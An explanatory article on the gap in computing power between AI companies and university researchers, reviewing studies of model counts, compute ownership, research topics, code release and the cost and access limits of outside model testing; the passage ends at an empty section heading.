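# The compute divide between industry and academia in machine learning

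## What the compute divide is and how wide it has grown

The compute divide is the gap in computing power between the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the university researchers who work on it. "Compute" means the computing power used to train, run or study AI models. In the early 2010s, academic groups trained most of the largest models, but companies now train nearly all of them.

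Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed used the term "compute divide" in 2020. The fullest measurement of the divide came in January 2024, from Tamay Besiroglu and five coauthors at the research institute Epoch, the MIT FutureTech group and other institutions. They examined how it affects who works on which problems, who advances the techniques, and the ability to test models for faults. They concluded that academia would probably play a smaller part in both research and testing. How far that conclusion holds depends on how wide the gap is and what causes it.

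### Counting compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It does this by adding and multiplying decimal numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations a machine can do each second.

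Most of the arithmetic in machine learning runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many operations at once. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, and since one chip may be several times as fast as another, counting chips can mislead. Epoch AI (formerly Epoch) therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia GPU. It divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, make 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

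Developers use compute in stages. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines pre-training as large-scale training on general-purpose data, such as text from across the web. Post-training then adapts the model with smaller or labelled datasets, and inference means running the finished model. Pre-training is usually the most expensive stage. A foundation model is a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

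Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the number of seconds they run, and the fraction of peak speed they reach in practice. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues assume 40% for that fraction in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The largest machine they found in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform roughly 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. A typical academic could use four GPUs at one time, according to a survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Four chips of the same quality as those in Colossus would perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, and would need some 4,000 years to match the Colossus total.

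### Who trains the largest models

Colossus and a four-GPU laboratory are extremes. To study how the whole field had shifted, Besiroglu and colleagues started from a database of about 650 notable models. A model qualified if it had at least 1,000 citations, was historically important, improved on the best previous result, was deployed in a notable setting, or was widely used.

The paper's counts exclude models that were notable only for being deployed or widely used. Companies have customers who can start using a model immediately, and universities mostly don't, so these criteria would add industry models such as the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. Part of industry's lead would then have come from the selection criteria. The exclusion works against the paper's thesis, which makes the result more credible.

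They then took the top quarter of models by training compute, relative to other models of the same period. The comparison has to be within a period because compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010, according to Pilz and colleagues, or more than a millionfold in a decade. Any fixed threshold would exclude every early model or admit nearly every recent one.

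In the early 2010s, academic teams produced about 65% of these compute-intensive models. Their share fell to about 10% by the early 2020s, and in 2022 industry-only teams produced 81%.

A drop this large is hard to dismiss, but the percentages are imprecise. A quarter of 650 is about 160 models at most, spread over many years, so the share for any single year rests on a few dozen models at best. A falling share also does not mean that academics trained smaller models than before. They may well have trained larger ones every year while the size of companies' models grew faster. The calculation excludes the other three quarters of notable models, where the academic share could have fallen less.

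The study also compared hardware at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Teams with industry affiliations reported hardware five times as powerful as that of academic teams, and about 30% of the industry teams exceeded the best academic set-up. It is unclear how many papers these figures are based on. The chart's caption gives 2,333, roughly the size of the whole conference, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, in which training compute could be inferred for only 109 models. Perhaps the sample was drawn from the 2,333. Either way, the comparison covers only teams that disclosed enough for someone to work out what they used.

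Incomplete disclosure weakens this kind of evidence. Hao and colleagues examined papers on foundation models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and found that only about 17% gave the number of GPUs used. They also surveyed authors, and for 140 papers they had both the published number and the author's own. In 46% of these, the author reported using more GPUs than the number published, often because some experiments were never published.

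The same study, however, found that the median accepted paper used four GPUs, with little difference between academic and industry papers. This is compatible with the fivefold difference at NeurIPS partly because a small number of papers used very large numbers of GPUs, which raised the mean to 46. When Hao and colleagues measured speed instead of counting chips, industry dominated the top of the range. Ordinary papers from companies and universities may therefore run on similar equipment, with the gap concentrated among the papers that use the most compute.

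The two studies also sort papers differently. Hao and colleagues assigned each paper to the institution of its senior author, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues recorded whether it had any industry coauthor. If a doctoral student and a company engineer train a model on the company's machines, and the student's professor signs as senior author, the paper is academic in the first study and industry-affiliated in the second. Such joint work would narrow the gap that Hao and colleagues measured and widen the one that Besiroglu and colleagues measured.

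### Why academics use less compute

Besiroglu and colleagues give four causes: funding, engineering staff, access to clusters, and the greater variety of academic research.

Funding is the most obvious reason for the divide. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the Colossus supercomputer cost $7 billion, and that the cost of the leading machines roughly doubled every year from 2019. A company can hope to earn that money back from its products, but a university has nothing to sell that would cover it.

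Running a large machine takes engineering expertise as well as money. When a model is too big for one chip, engineers have to split the work across many, keep the chips in step and recover when some fail. The 2024 paper offers some evidence that this expertise is found mainly in companies. Topics such as training parallelism, memory efficiency and training stability came up often in prominent industry papers on language processing but were mostly absent from top academic papers. This could mean that universities are short of engineers, but it could also mean that academics have plenty of engineering talent and no large training runs to practise it on.

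A cluster is a set of chips with links fast enough for all of them to work on one model. Some company laboratories, such as Google DeepMind, have a parent company that owns clusters. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies under very large contracts. A university group with a single grant is in a far weaker position, even when the grant would cover a few weeks of computing.

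The fourth cause is that academics work on a wider range of problems, many of which need little compute. Someone who proves theorems about learning algorithms, or designs methods for small medical datasets, has no use for ten thousand GPUs. To the extent that this explains the gap, academics use less compute because they need less.

The compute that researchers use can differ from the compute available to them. Besiroglu and colleagues measured use, from published models and papers, and inferred access from it. That inference is reasonable for the very largest models, where nobody doubts that universities lack the machines, but less reliable for smaller ones. Hao and colleagues found that only papers on pre-training used significantly more GPUs than the rest, and that these made up just 13% of their sample. Perhaps few researchers want to study pre-training, or perhaps many do but choose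 other topics because they know they can't get enough compute. The published papers would look the same in either case.

### How the gap has changed since 2022

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts notable models using Epoch's database. Of the 95 from 2025, companies produced 87 and academia produced one. Companies and academia collaborated on five more, and other kinds of organisation produced the remaining two. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that Epoch had found no notable models from academia for 2024.

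Industry's share of 87 out of 95 models in 2025, or 92%, is not directly comparable with the 81% for 2022, because the 81% is a share of the top quarter by compute and the 2025 count includes every notable model. The entry criteria also differ. Epoch AI now includes models with more than a million monthly users, which is close to the criterion that Besiroglu and colleagues had removed for favouring industry. It also includes models that cost more than $1 million to train (or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is more), which few university groups could afford. The citation threshold has risen to 5,000, which hardly any model reaches within months of its release. A university model from 2025 therefore had to qualify mainly by beating the best previous result or by the judgement of Epoch's staff.

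The count also depends on how Epoch classifies mixed teams. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) explains that Epoch calls a model a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side. A model built by two professors and twenty company engineers therefore counts as industry. Stanford HAI warns that the database is a curated selection, not a census. One can fairly conclude from the 2025 count that academic teams working alone have almost vanished from the list, but the list's rules make it hard for them to appear.

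Besiroglu and colleagues remark that the divide may be smaller in China. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four of the 95 notable models of 2025, more than any other university, but this is weak evidence because a count of models doesn't show who supplied the compute. A gap can also be narrow because industry has less compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of world AI compute at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

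Another measure of the divide is who owns the machines. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, large installations of AI chips on a single site, and classified each by owner. Companies' share of total performance doubled from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, but the ratio of company capacity to all other capacity grew about sixfold, from 0.67 (40/60) to 4 (80/20).

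"Everyone else" includes machines in joint public and private ownership. In a breakdown for May 2025, Epoch AI gives private owners 80%, mixed owners 11%, and governments and universities together 9%. The ratio of private to public capacity was nearly nine to one, about thirteen times the 2019 ratio. Over this period, public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private capacity by a factor of 2.7.

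The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch's 90% interval for the private share is 69% to 87%, or about 2 to 7 times the share of all other owners combined. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably higher than the estimate.

The public share of compute overstates what universities own, because "public" also covers government machines. The largest public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, but it belongs to Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and graduate students cannot freely use it. However, Pilz and colleagues point out that public bodies can rent private machines through the cloud, so universities can use more compute than they own.

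Ownership is an imperfect guide within industry as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, yet they rent much of it out. The newest data follow the users instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives these median estimates of what five American developers were using in December 2025:

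| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure had been about 103,000 two years earlier, so it grew roughly 17-fold. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users, and a fair comparison with a university would exclude that half. The rest, used for research and training, was still equivalent to more than 800,000 H100s.

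The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, compared with Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a more tentative estimate from May, also put the same five developers at under half of the world's operational AI compute. The rest is in use too, but academics may account for little of it. Likely uses include smaller developers' work, companies running openly published models, and social media recommendation systems. Epoch gives no figure for universities, so academic researchers' share of the world's AI compute is unknown.

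## How limited compute affects what academics study

Researchers who can't get much compute can choose questions that need little of it. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that academics have done this by moving away from topics where experiments need a lot of compute and by increasingly studying models that companies have trained and released.

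### Compute words and academic authorship

The evidence for the move away from compute-intensive topics comes from the words in abstracts. Besiroglu and colleagues took about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, covering 25 large sub-fields of machine learning, from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. To find words that indicate heavy computing, they picked about 40 terms, such as "GPU", "parallelism" and "large-scale", from the most common words in abstracts about models that used at least 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared how often these terms appeared in a topic with the share of its papers whose authors all work at academic institutions.

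A 10% rise in compute words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by academic-only teams. In a topic where that share is 80%, this would mean a fall to 78.6% (or 78.3% if the 1.73 means percentage points). If the same relationship holds for larger changes, a doubling of compute words would be associated with a fall from 80% to about 70%. The relationship was steeper in language modelling, where a 10% rise was associated with a 2.76% fall, and a doubling would be associated with a fall from 80% to about 65%.

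But compute words grew by 17.8% in academic abstracts and 33.0% in industry abstracts, rather than doubling. If these figures cover the whole period, as seems likely, the regression implies a fall of only about two to four percentage points in the 80% topic.

The difference between the two growth rates also suggests another explanation, which is that academics may have stayed while company researchers arrived and wrote more about compute. For example, if a topic has 90 academic abstracts with one compute word each and 10 company abstracts with two each, the average is 1.1 words and the academic share is 90%. Adding ten more company abstracts with two compute words each raises the average to 1.18 and lowers the academic share to 82%, even though every academic is still working on the same topic and writing in the same way.

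The choice of words makes this concern more serious. Besiroglu and colleagues took them from abstracts about very large models, many of which companies built, so the list partly reflects how company researchers write. It includes the company model names "GPT" and "Megatron", as well as general words such as "size", "memory" and "engineering", which also appear in papers that need no special hardware. They report that the negative relationship holds under reasonable changes to the list. That addresses the problem of general words, but even a better list would still reflect the arrival of industry authors.

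### Which universities lost ground

A stronger test needs an estimate of what academics would have published if AI had not come to depend so heavily on GPUs. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) tries to estimate this from 171,394 papers at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ahmed and Wahed treat 2012 as the turning point, when a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image recognition contest with results that surprised most of the field. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then spread quickly through AI research.

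Ten of the conferences covered AI and 47 covered other parts of computer science. The method, called synthetic control, combines the other conferences into a weighted mix that closely matches the AI conferences before 2012. The later record of this mix serves as an estimate of what would have happened at the AI conferences without deep learning. Ahmed and Wahed used a generalised version, which also allows for the total number of papers at each conference. The differences between the actual and estimated numbers, using the QS world ranking of universities, were:

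| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

The researchers checked their method by applying it to software engineering conferences, where deep learning should have made little difference, and found no effect. They also found none when they used 2009 as a false turning point. Both checks used technology firms' papers, so they support the result for companies more directly than the results for universities. When the researchers split the credit for each paper among its coauthors, every group of universities ranked below 50 lost ground.

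Academia as a whole therefore did not retreat from AI. The top 50 universities gained almost as much as the technology firms, often by working with them. Joint papers by companies and universities rose by 41 per conference a year, compared with 8 for papers by companies alone. These joint papers are a further problem for the keyword regression, because a paper that a professor writes with Google engineers is left out of the academic-only count even though the professor still works on the topic.

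Lower-ranked universities published fewer papers than the method predicted, but they may still have published more than before, because AI conferences grew. The design also measures the effect of deep learning, which required large datasets and scarce expertise as well as compute, and the big companies had all three. For the role of compute in particular, Ahmed and Wahed rely on a text analysis of papers, which showed that large technology firms published more on deep learning than universities did. That is consistent with their explanation, but differences in data or hiring could also explain it.

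### Building models and using released ones

Compute limits work on the largest models much more directly, because training one requires so much of it. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022. Companies alone made 16, academic institutions alone made one, and collaborations and other organisations made the other six. The largest model that an academic-led team had trained on unlabelled data was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. The team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but training still took less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model.

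Academics who can't train a large model can often download one. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, other people can run and modify it. Google did this in 2018 with the language model BERT. Besiroglu and colleagues counted papers at the NeurIPS conference that studied or adapted BERT and its close relatives, leaving out papers that only used them for comparison. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65 papers, or about 3% of the conference. Company researchers also publish at NeurIPS, so the count shows that BERT became popular, but not that academics in particular turned to it.

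Companies benefit from releasing models because outside researchers find faults and make improvements for free, and new employees need less training if they already know the company's tools. Besiroglu and colleagues add that a release can draw academics towards questions that interest the company. This seems plausible, but a count of BERT papers can't show what their authors would otherwise have studied.

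*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) gives a later and broader picture. It sorts 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 by whether they extended a foundation model (for example, by training it further), used one unchanged, or only mentioned one. Between 2018–2022 and 2023–2025, the share of papers that extended a model fell from 17.0% to 14.9%, while the share that used one unchanged rose from 17.8% to 21.4%. These shifts are modest, and the language model used to sort the papers made some mistakes. The number of papers per year also roughly tripled, so many more papers extended a model even though their share fell.

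In computer science, the share of these papers with an industry coauthor fell from 19.2% to 9.1%. Authorship is a poor guide to how much research depends on industry, however, because more academics were using ready-made models, many of them from companies. The measure in the keyword regression would miss this dependence and suggest that academics had regained some of their share of the research after 2022.

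Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 foundation-model papers with senior authors in academia and 1,425 with senior authors in industry between 2022 and 2024. Academics therefore led about three-quarters of this research, typically with four GPUs. Nearly half of the papers dealt with inference and more than a third with post-training, which left few on pre-training. Researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others. Academics have produced most of the published research on how to adapt and use foundation models. Besiroglu and colleagues describe them as sidelined from foundation-model research, which is true of building the largest models.

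### Compute and citations

Limited compute might still confine academics to less important work. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, looked at whether papers that used more hardware have more influence. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from 13,921 papers at three leading language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They measured each paper's GPU capability by multiplying the number of GPUs by the peak speed of each.

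In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top 20% of papers by computing capability accounted for 84–90% of total capability but received 27–32% of citations. They would have received about 20% if hardware made no difference, so papers with more capability had some advantage. When Chen and colleagues controlled for year, conference, topic and team size, ten times the capability was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank within its topic and year. A second ranking method gave a rise of only 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Hao and colleagues also found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, although the link was stronger when they measured total speed.

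Both studies depend on what authors disclose. Only 38.5% of the papers that Chen and colleagues examined gave both the type and number of GPUs, and disclosure was rarer still in the foundation-model papers. If the teams with the most hardware are the least willing to describe it, both studies miss the top of the range. After allowing for year, conference and topic, Chen and colleagues found that the kind of organisation did little to predict which papers reported their GPUs. This is reassuring, but their measure also ignores how long the GPUs ran, so eight GPUs count the same whether a team used them for an hour or three months. A team that queries a company's model over the internet may have no GPUs to report.

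Even with better reporting, citation data would cover only finished papers. Suppose a group with four GPUs wants to compare two ways of pre-training a model, finds that it lacks the compute, and writes a well-cited paper about the errors of an existing model instead. In the data, this group would look like evidence that a shortage of compute is no obstacle, because the comparison it gave up doesn't appear anywhere.

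*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how missing experiments can mislead researchers. When the model CLIP proved very good at linking images with text, researchers gave much of the credit to its training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. Controlled experiments later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. The paper argues that the field may have settled on one approach too early, and that it would explore more alternatives if smaller groups could afford such experiments.

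### What a university group could train in 2024

Asking researchers what they would do with more compute can reveal studies that nobody attempted. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Only 17% pre-trained any models with fewer than a billion parameters. Most would have run more compute-intensive experiments if they had better hardware.

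These answers suggest that the shortage of academic work on pre-training comes at least partly from a lack of compute, not just a lack of interest. But the sample was small, at fifty people, and the survey spread by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic chat groups, so researchers unhappy with their equipment may have been more likely to reply.

The same team estimated how long published models would take to train on such equipment. They kept the original training recipes, timed a few steps on various GPUs, and calculated the length of the full run. For each set-up, they searched for the fastest combination of techniques, such as splitting a model across several chips or recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

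Training Pythia-1B, an openly published language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. With the best settings, four Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, could do the same training in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. With default settings, they would have taken 41 days. Part of the obstacle was therefore knowing how to use the hardware well, and Khandelwal and colleagues published their software so that others could find good settings. By 2024, an academic group with four A100s and a few weeks to wait could train a model of a size that academics alone had produced only once in 2022.

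Training the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters would have taken 170 days on four A100s. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, half of all projects took 123 days or less from start to finish, so a single training run would take longer than a typical project. A controlled comparison needs at least two runs, which would take nearly a year. Eight H100s could finish one run in 32 days, but a machine with eight of them cost about $250,000, and only 10% of the academics surveyed in 2024 had access to any H100s.

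Equipment has improved since the start of the decade, though perhaps less than expected. Among papers that gave enough detail, Chen and colleagues found that median GPU capability rose from 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is almost exactly the peak speed of four A100s, so the 2024 benchmark was still a reasonable guide a year later for a typical paper in language research.

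### The cost of using AI to do research

Researchers now need compute for more than training and testing models. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, can write code and run experiments for them, and every task uses compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Fortune (2026) reported a figure of just over $600 for mid-August. That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

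Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 for each researcher. The machine with four A100s in the 2024 benchmark cost about $85,000, which would pay for 35 days of AI use at that rate. Heavy use doesn't prove that the research is better, and OpenAI's real costs are probably lower because it doesn't pay list prices for its own models. A university group would have to pay those prices unless it received a discount or free credits.

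If AI agents make researchers much more productive, the compute divide will affect subjects that it hasn't affected so far. Even theorists may soon be competing with company researchers who have hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of AI to help them.

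## How the divide affects outside testing of AI models

When companies build most of the leading AI models, people outside those companies may find it harder to check the models for faults. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that the compute divide reduces scrutiny, by which they mean testing, validation and critical evaluation. Their argument has five steps, and the support for them varies a great deal:

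| Step | Support in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|
| Companies make most compute-intensive models | Counts of notable models |
| Companies share less of their work than academics do | A regression on code release at one conference |
| Less sharing leads to less outside testing | Argument only |
| Companies may have too little incentive to test their own models | Argument only |
| Models therefore receive less scrutiny | Inference from the other steps |

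The paper doesn't measure scrutiny itself, such as the number of outside tests per model or the share of faults that outsiders found. It therefore can't show that scrutiny fell, or that more compute for universities would have increased it. The counts leave little doubt that companies make most of the largest models, so whether the conclusion holds depends on the other steps in the argument.

### Code release at NeurIPS

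The only statistical test concerns whether researchers publish the code for their models. Besiroglu and colleagues took a random sample of NeurIPS papers (565 according to the main text, 519 according to a chart caption) and found 94 that presented a new model. They recorded how many authors came from industry and whether the code was available. It was available for 69 of the 94 papers.

They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of code release (the probability of release divided by the probability of no release) changed with the industry share of authors. After adjusting for the year and the number of authors, the coefficient on industry share was −1.52. The estimated odds of code release for an all-industry team were therefore e^(−1.52), or about 0.22, times those for an all-academic team.

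All-academic teams released code for 81.4% of their papers, which is odds of 4.38 (0.814/0.186). Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.22 gives odds of about 0.96 for an all-industry team, or a probability of 49% (0.96/1.96). The paper describes industry-only teams as about 32% less likely to release code, but the fall from 81.4% to 49% is 32 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms.

The test is some evidence that industry teams released code less often, but its estimate of the difference is very imprecise. The coefficient is −1.52 with a standard error of 0.719, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −2.93 to −0.11. That corresponds to an odds ratio between 0.05 and 0.90, and to a release rate for all-industry teams between 19% and 80%. At the top of that range, companies would share code almost as often as universities.

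A direct comparison of the two groups gives even weaker evidence. In a sample of 94 papers, 81.40% must be 35 of the 43 papers with no industry authors. That leaves 34 of 51, or 67%, for teams with at least one industry author. With groups this small, the 15-point gap could well be due to chance. The regression gets 49% by extending the trend to teams with no academics, but industry authors made up about half of the average team in that group of 51.

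Releasing code was also quickly becoming more common. In the same regression, the odds of code release in 2021 were about eight times those in the baseline year. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS, and found that the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Since the regression data end in 2021, the gap between companies and universities may be quite different now.

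Among notable models, the trend has gone the other way. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and only four had open-source training code. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had none. Both trends can be true because most conference papers don't introduce a notable model. The makers of the best-known models now share little of their training code, but the 2025 count can't show that companies share less than universities, because universities alone made only one of the 95.

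### Whether sharing leads to testing

Outsiders can check a result more easily when they have the code and data behind it. In a study that Coakley and colleagues draw on, Odd Erik Gundersen and others tried to reproduce published AI experiments. They succeeded with six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but with only five of 15 that shared data alone. The samples are small, but the difference is what one would expect.

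Testing a finished model requires different access from reproducing an experiment. Training code helps researchers repeat the training, though few universities could afford to do that for the largest models. To find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a researcher mainly needs to be able to ask it questions. Companies offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an API (application programming interface), which lets outsiders send inputs to a model on the company's computers and receive its outputs. A company can therefore let more people test a model even while disclosing less about it.

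Someone who uses a model through an API can't inspect its parameters or its training data. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. An outsider may find that a model treats two groups of people differently but have no way to learn why.

### Incentives to look for faults

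Companies have good reason to test their own models, because customers will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. They can also observe how their products behave with millions of users. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the companies have the logs of those conversations, along with safety incident reports and internal test results.

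Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that these incentives are strong enough. Many customers don't understand the risks of AI, so a safer product may not sell much better, and regulators who don't understand those risks will struggle to write good rules. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, fall on society rather than the company. A developer that spends months on testing may also lose the market to a faster rival.

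Interviews with developers give some support to this view. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental effects to avoid looking bad. The sample was small, and the interviews concerned social effects such as bias, privacy and energy use. Companies may have stronger reasons to test for faults that would embarrass them immediately, and interviewees said that developers test heavily for offensive or harmful content.

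Academics can criticise a company's products without risking their jobs, especially if they have tenure, and their careers depend on publishing. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the example of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender and coauthors discussed the risks of large language models. Some of them worked at Google, and one, Timnit Gebru, left the company in a dispute over the paper. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a report that Google fired her, while Google described her departure as a resignation. The episode is a good argument for independence, but it has little to do with compute, because the paper was a critique based mainly on existing research and required no large experiments.

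Strauss and colleagues compared papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', with credit for joint papers divided among the institutions. Company papers concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, while universities did most of the research on bias. The universities also published 53 papers on misinformation, compared with the companies' eight. Only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers covered high-risk uses and harms after release.

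### The cost of testing

Testing a model costs far less than training one, which is a serious objection to the argument that the compute divide limits outside testing. If a test costs a few hundred dollars, a university can run it without a supercomputer. Outsiders would then be limited by a lack of permission to test and a lack of information about the model, which more GPUs would not fix.

Some outside tests are cheap. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) describes testing ten models for errors on 1,295 scientific queries for about $350 in total. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for testing one AI agent on eight benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method).

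Costs rise quickly when researchers compare many agents or use longer tasks. An agent may read files, run programs and correct its own mistakes for hours, and the researcher pays for every step. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a cost of more than $2,200 for running the most expensive of three models once through a single software benchmark. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total.

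Even that paid for only one run of each combination. Agents' results vary between runs, so a single run can be misleading. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, cites a customer service benchmark on which success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. According to the article, one agent's attempt at PaperBench, which involves reproducing 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500. OpenAI made a cheaper version because many groups couldn't afford the full one.

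Testing open-weight models avoids the API fees but requires hardware to run them. When Stanford researchers tested language models on 42 tasks in 2022, the largest open models took up to 4,200 GPU-hours each. That would take about six weeks of continuous running on the four GPUs a typical academic has, if the model fit in their memory.

Published cost figures can be far too high, however. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated one evaluation with a published cost of $489 and arrived at $42. The difference came from the accounting for cached prompts, which a provider stores to avoid processing the same text again. Researchers can save money by using fewer tasks. For older benchmarks with fixed questions, they can cut compute by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the largest reductions so far are by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

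Even small sums can affect the quality of research. *Tracing the Cascade* cites the prohibitive cost of repeating its $350 test as the reason it has no error bars. Five repeats at the same price would have cost $1,750. A modest grant would cover that, so this is not much of an argument for a national supercomputer. But money for testing is scarce in universities, and most of the academics in the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had no budget for cloud computing. Even $320,000 is tiny compared with the $50 million or more that it takes to train a leading model, but not compared with a typical research grant.

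Permission may limit outside testing more than compute does, especially for models that a company hasn't released. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with capped use, so they can't run large tests in time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the independent evaluator METR, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily and that testers "have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short deadlines, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. A university with its own supercomputer would face the same cap, because an unreleased model runs on the company's machines. This is a reason to consider structured access and third-party auditing, which Besiroglu and colleagues also recommend, in addition to more compute.

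### Who publishes evaluations

The shortage of compute has not driven academics out of designing and publishing tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Academics alone wrote about half of them, mixed teams about 41%, and company researchers alone 7%. The papers came from six research conferences, where academics publish most, and the count omits any unpublished company tests. The count also measures quantity more than quality. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which fits the complaint that repeated runs are expensive, though habit could also explain it.

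Reuel and colleagues studied who evaluates models for bias, privacy, environmental costs and other social effects. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. On a 0-to-3 scale for detail, the developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

The comparison favours the third parties because of how the researchers selected sources. They searched for outside studies of these particular subjects and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, but they counted a developer's report even if it didn't mention the subject, in which case it scored zero. The third parties also include companies and non-profit groups that test other developers' models. Still, outsiders clearly publish a great deal of testing. They provided much less information on energy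 use, costs and the working conditions of people who label data, because only the developers have that information, so more compute for universities would not fill those gaps.

Strauss and colleagues found 795 safety and reliability papers from the six universities and 383 from the five companies. The companies received more citations, though, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more than any of the universities. Citations measure influence on other researchers, and a paper that reveals a fault in one company's product can be valuable even if few researchers cite it.

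These counts show that outside testing continues on a large scale, but they do not measure how much of the newest systems' abilities it covers. Academics could publish more evaluations every year and still examine a shrinking share of what those systems can do.

### Researchers who leave for companies

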